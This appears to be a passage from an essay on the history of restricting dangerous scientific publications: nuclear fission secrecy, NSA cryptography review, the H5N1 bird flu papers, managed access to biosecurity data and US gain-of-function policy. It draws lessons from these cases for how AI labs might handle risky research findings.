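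On 31 March his group proposed a pact by telegram. Laboratories would keep sending papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

Joliot-Curie refused. His team believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only backers, as far as they knew, were two refugees. If someone else published first, they might also lose funding for research on nuclear power. And an American news release had already described related work. (The official US history, Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter already published in the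 *Physical Review*.)

The Columbia group gave up and released its papers. On 22 April the French published their estimate of the missing number, which prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

A single laboratory, in Paris, had defeated a plan that nearly everyone else accepted. But the secret might not have lasted long even if the laboratory had agreed. Niels Bohr went along with the plan but doubted that it could hide important results from military experts, and newspapers were already discussing chain reactions.

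### What a committee of physicists stopped

After war broke out in Europe, a US government committee on uranium left the physicists to censor themselves. Szilard withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded other authors, one at a time, to withhold theirs.

The most valuable secret was probably a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and would therefore work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it, but a senior colleague eventually persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but they never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

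Szilard could persuade authors individually only if he knew about their papers. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists who hadn't seen the connection between their work and a bomb. The paper described the first step towards making plutonium, which can fuel one.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before publication. The members circulated the papers by post, released the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and credit to the authors.

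Within weeks this voluntary committee controlled American publications on fission. Germany was defeating France at the time, which made physicists more willing to cooperate. It also helped that nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office. AI research has no such bottleneck, because a lab can post a paper on its own website.

The committee could not hide that papers had stopped appearing. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer printed research on fission. He inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His letter may not have been decisive, since Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research. But anyone who read the journals could have noticed the same gap, and TIME reported that scientific bodies had announced voluntary censorship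 and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

An AI lab that suddenly stops publishing on one method could give its rivals a similar hint. It would reveal less if it had restricted the whole subject before it had anything to hide.

### A law that made ideas secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government control over "restricted data", a category that Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes as new and sweeping. The category covered information about making atomic weapons and their fuel, including ideas people developed without government help. This information was secret from the start unless the government decided otherwise.

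The Act came too late to protect the secrets spies had already given the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949. It also cut off Britain, a wartime partner, which then built its own bomb. And the government could not control what outsiders worked out for themselves. *Physics Today* (2012) recounts how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania extrapolated from the official history of the bomb to subjects it had left out. By early 1946 they had compiled a book manuscript.

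A federal court tested this kind of secrecy in 1979, when the government asked a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and relied on public sources and interviews.

American courts are very reluctant to grant a prior restraint, an order that blocks publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In *United States v. The Progressive*, however, Judge Robert Warren blocked the magazine's article because he feared that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war.

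While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government dropped the case and *The Progressive* published the article, so the appeal court never decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret. The order had also bound only one publisher, although other people could work out the same information.

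A law requiring government approval for AI papers would face a similar constitutional challenge. Officials could argue that a working attack on hospital software poses a direct and immediate danger. That would be much harder to show for a training method, because its harm depends on what other labs do with it. Courts might also treat a model's weights differently from a written explanation, but they haven't settled that question.

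### Cryptographers who submitted their papers

The government has more freedom to restrict research when it pays for the work or when researchers agree to a review. In the late 1970s the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried about university research on encryption. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes several ways officials tried to control this research.

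The harshest measure was a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist, had tried to patent. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described the invention to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reason, end date or route of appeal, and the government withdrew it after public protests. A milder condition in one National Science Foundation grant required the researcher to report any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided.

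A group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer then considered making all authors submit their cryptography papers to the agency. They rejected the idea, partly because they couldn't judge the need for secrecy. They proposed a voluntary system, which began in 1981:

1. The author sends a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time.
2. The NSA reviews it promptly and explains, as far as it can, any changes or delay it wants.
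3. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a five-person committee. The NSA's director chooses two members, and the president's science adviser chooses three.
4. The author and the journal can still publish whatever the committee says.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in only two, which it resolved with the authors, so the burden on researchers was small. But these figures can't show whether the system would have stopped a determined author, who could avoid submitting the paper. The NSA worried that a paper reporting a major breakthrough might slip through.

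Davida, a member of the group, opposed any restraint. He argued that basic research is hard to separate from knowledge that people can apply directly, and that voluntary review could be a first step towards compulsory review.

The NSA also had a conflict of interest, since better public encryption could make its work harder. Wallerstein notes that too much secrecy could harm national security if it left businesses with weak protection against fraud and sabotage. An agency that breaks codes may give that harm too little weight, which is a good reason to let outsiders choose most members of an appeal committee.

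He doubted that the system would suit other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work. AI as a whole is far too large for such a system, but a similar review might be practical for the few papers in which frontier labs describe new cyberattack methods.

### Bird flu papers that nobody could half publish

In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team in Wisconsin. Several groups made decisions about their papers.

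| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| September 2011 | Fouchier announces his results at a conference in Malta |
| 21 November 2011 | A US advisory board recommends leaving out the methods |
| 20 December 2011 | The US government says publicly that it has asked the authors and journals to do so |
| 20 January 2012 | 39 flu researchers announce a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extend to about a year |
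| February 2012 | The World Health Organization advises full publication |
| 29–30 March 2012 | The advisory board reverses its recommendation |
| April 2012 | The Dutch government grants Fouchier an export licence, and the US health secretary accepts the board's new advice |
| May and June 2012 | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper, then *Science* publishes Fouchier's |

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) spent more than five weeks and exchanged hundreds of emails on its first decision about the H5N1 bird flu research, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The board wanted the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The request was not binding, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The government promised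 to find a secure way to give the details to people who needed them for public health.

By March it still had no such system. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* reports that export-control laws would have blocked sharing of the missing data if the journals had published redacted papers. One board member said the board would have preferred to keep its original recommendation. The lack of a legal way to share the details seems to have pushed the board towards publishing them.

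The members also disagreed about the danger. After reviewing the revised papers and new evidence, they approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously but Fouchier's by only 12 votes to 6, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

| | Majority on Fouchier's paper | Minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could someone misuse it soon? | No, because the altered virus didn't seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, because it seemed to be both |
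| Would it help public health? | It could improve monitoring of the virus and preparation for a pandemic | Probably not soon, and it could distract from mutations that occur in nature |
| What about other countries? | Secrecy could damage cooperation against flu | Cooperation mattered, but the benefits of sharing would be slow to arrive |

An expert panel can make the decision to restrict a paper or publish it more careful, but here 18 people read the same paper and a third of them disagreed with the rest. If the majority was wrong, nobody could correct the mistake after June 2012.

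The researchers' pause restricted experiments, while the board's advice was about papers. Scientists kept to the pause even though it was voluntary, perhaps because they expected it to be temporary and few laboratories could do the work.

The Dutch government had more legal power than the board. Many officials wanted to block publication, but the only law they could use was meant to control exports of weapons technology. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Fouchier risked up to six years in prison if he published without a licence. He applied for one under protest.

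Fouchier's employer challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in 2013. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled that judgment, reasoning that the employer had no grounds for complaint because Fouchier had received the licence. This left open whether a government can demand a licence for a scientific paper. A researcher who wants an answer would apparently have to refuse to apply, or go to court before applying.

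The licence also came late, after Fouchier had announced his main results in Malta. Koos van der Bruggen, who had helped develop a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, wanted a permanent commission that scientists could consult throughout a project. The government preferred to rely on its own export and biosecurity offices. Van der Bruggen objected that these offices weren't independent. Fouchier had been on the advisory board for the code of conduct and believed his experiments complied with it.

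### A non-profit that decides who may read

A later group of researchers built the restricted-sharing system that the flu board had lacked. Companies that make DNA to order use software to look for dangerous requests. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that this software often missed harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. They showed an early paper to a biosecurity official at the White House's National Security Council, who advised them not to distribute it, according to The Tech (2025).

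The researchers alerted an industry group and government experts, then worked on fixes before publishing, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). The journal *Science* published the results in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. The authors and the journal withheld some of the data and software. They asked the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, to decide who could access them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

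Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement as tiered access, with tighter limits on more dangerous material. A researcher applies to IBBIS and states who they are, where they work and what they want to do. Biosecurity experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. It isn't clear where an unsuccessful applicant can appeal. That could matter most to a scientist at a little-known institution, who may have a good reason to ask but few contacts to vouch for them.

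Because IBBIS decides who can read the data, Microsoft can't refuse a competitor or critic on its own. IBBIS isn't completely separate from the research, since Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the paper, worked there. IBBIS also can't stop an approved reader from leaking the data or another team from making the same discovery. But the public learned about the weakness, the companies could repair their software, and other researchers can apply to check the results.

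In the hospital case, a third party could likewise decide which researchers may see the full test once the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would extend tiered access to AI tools for biology, based on the tool's risk and checks on the user. This can work better for a tool than for a document, because a provider that runs the tool itself can see how people use it and revoke their access.

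### Stopping the experiment instead of the paper

On 20 July 2026 the United States Government adopted a policy meant to prevent dangerous findings from being made. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a disease-causing organism more harmful. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the policy, interprets it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

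The policy replaces 2024 rules that relied mainly on lists of organisms. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that institutions must now assess all the life sciences research they propose or carry out. If a project might fall into a banned category, a government-wide independent body reviews it. An institution that violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

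Preventing an experiment is more reliable than censoring its results, because there is nothing to leak. But reviewers have to judge the project before anyone knows what it will find, so a vague rule can also stop useful work. Fouchier's results surprised even his own team. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lenient or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Officials had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects remain suspended.

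The government's power comes mainly from its funding. Jones Day (2026) quotes the policy's statement that "additional statutory action is required" to stop such research throughout the United States. A privately funded company could still do the research unless another law prohibited it.

Research done only on computers generally falls outside the funding ban unless it leads to a dangerous organism. An AI lab could therefore produce a dangerous biological design without breaking the ban, as long as nobody made the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of federal agencies will monitor how AI and biology develop together.

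The government has also imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. These rules can help even after dangerous biological information has leaked, because an attacker also needs materials. Someone with the hospital attack code may need only a computer, so fewer safeguards remain if a rule restricting information about cyberattacks fails.

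### Mistakes and advantages that secrecy protects

Secrecy can also keep allies from correcting a mistake. The Americans' silence about carbon helped keep German scientists from learning that they were wrong to reject it. But French physicists who escaped to England had also rejected carbon, and the British followed their advice. Weart thinks the unpublished American measurement could have led them to a different approach.

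An AI lab could repeat this error if it shared the result of a flawed safety test but withheld the test itself. Other labs might trust the result because they couldn't check the method. Giving a few qualified outsiders the full test would reduce that risk without publishing details that attackers could use.

Secrecy also harms some researchers more than others. Szilard recognised that physicists who were not yet well known gave up more by not publishing, and suggested extra pay for them. Established scientists were also more likely to see the manuscripts that circulated privately. Smaller AI developers would be at a similar disadvantage if the leading labs shared a dangerous method only among themselves.

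A rule restricting publication is easier to trust if someone with no stake in the secret reviews it on a fixed date. The lab would then have to justify continued secrecy, even if the danger had passed and only the commercial advantage remained.
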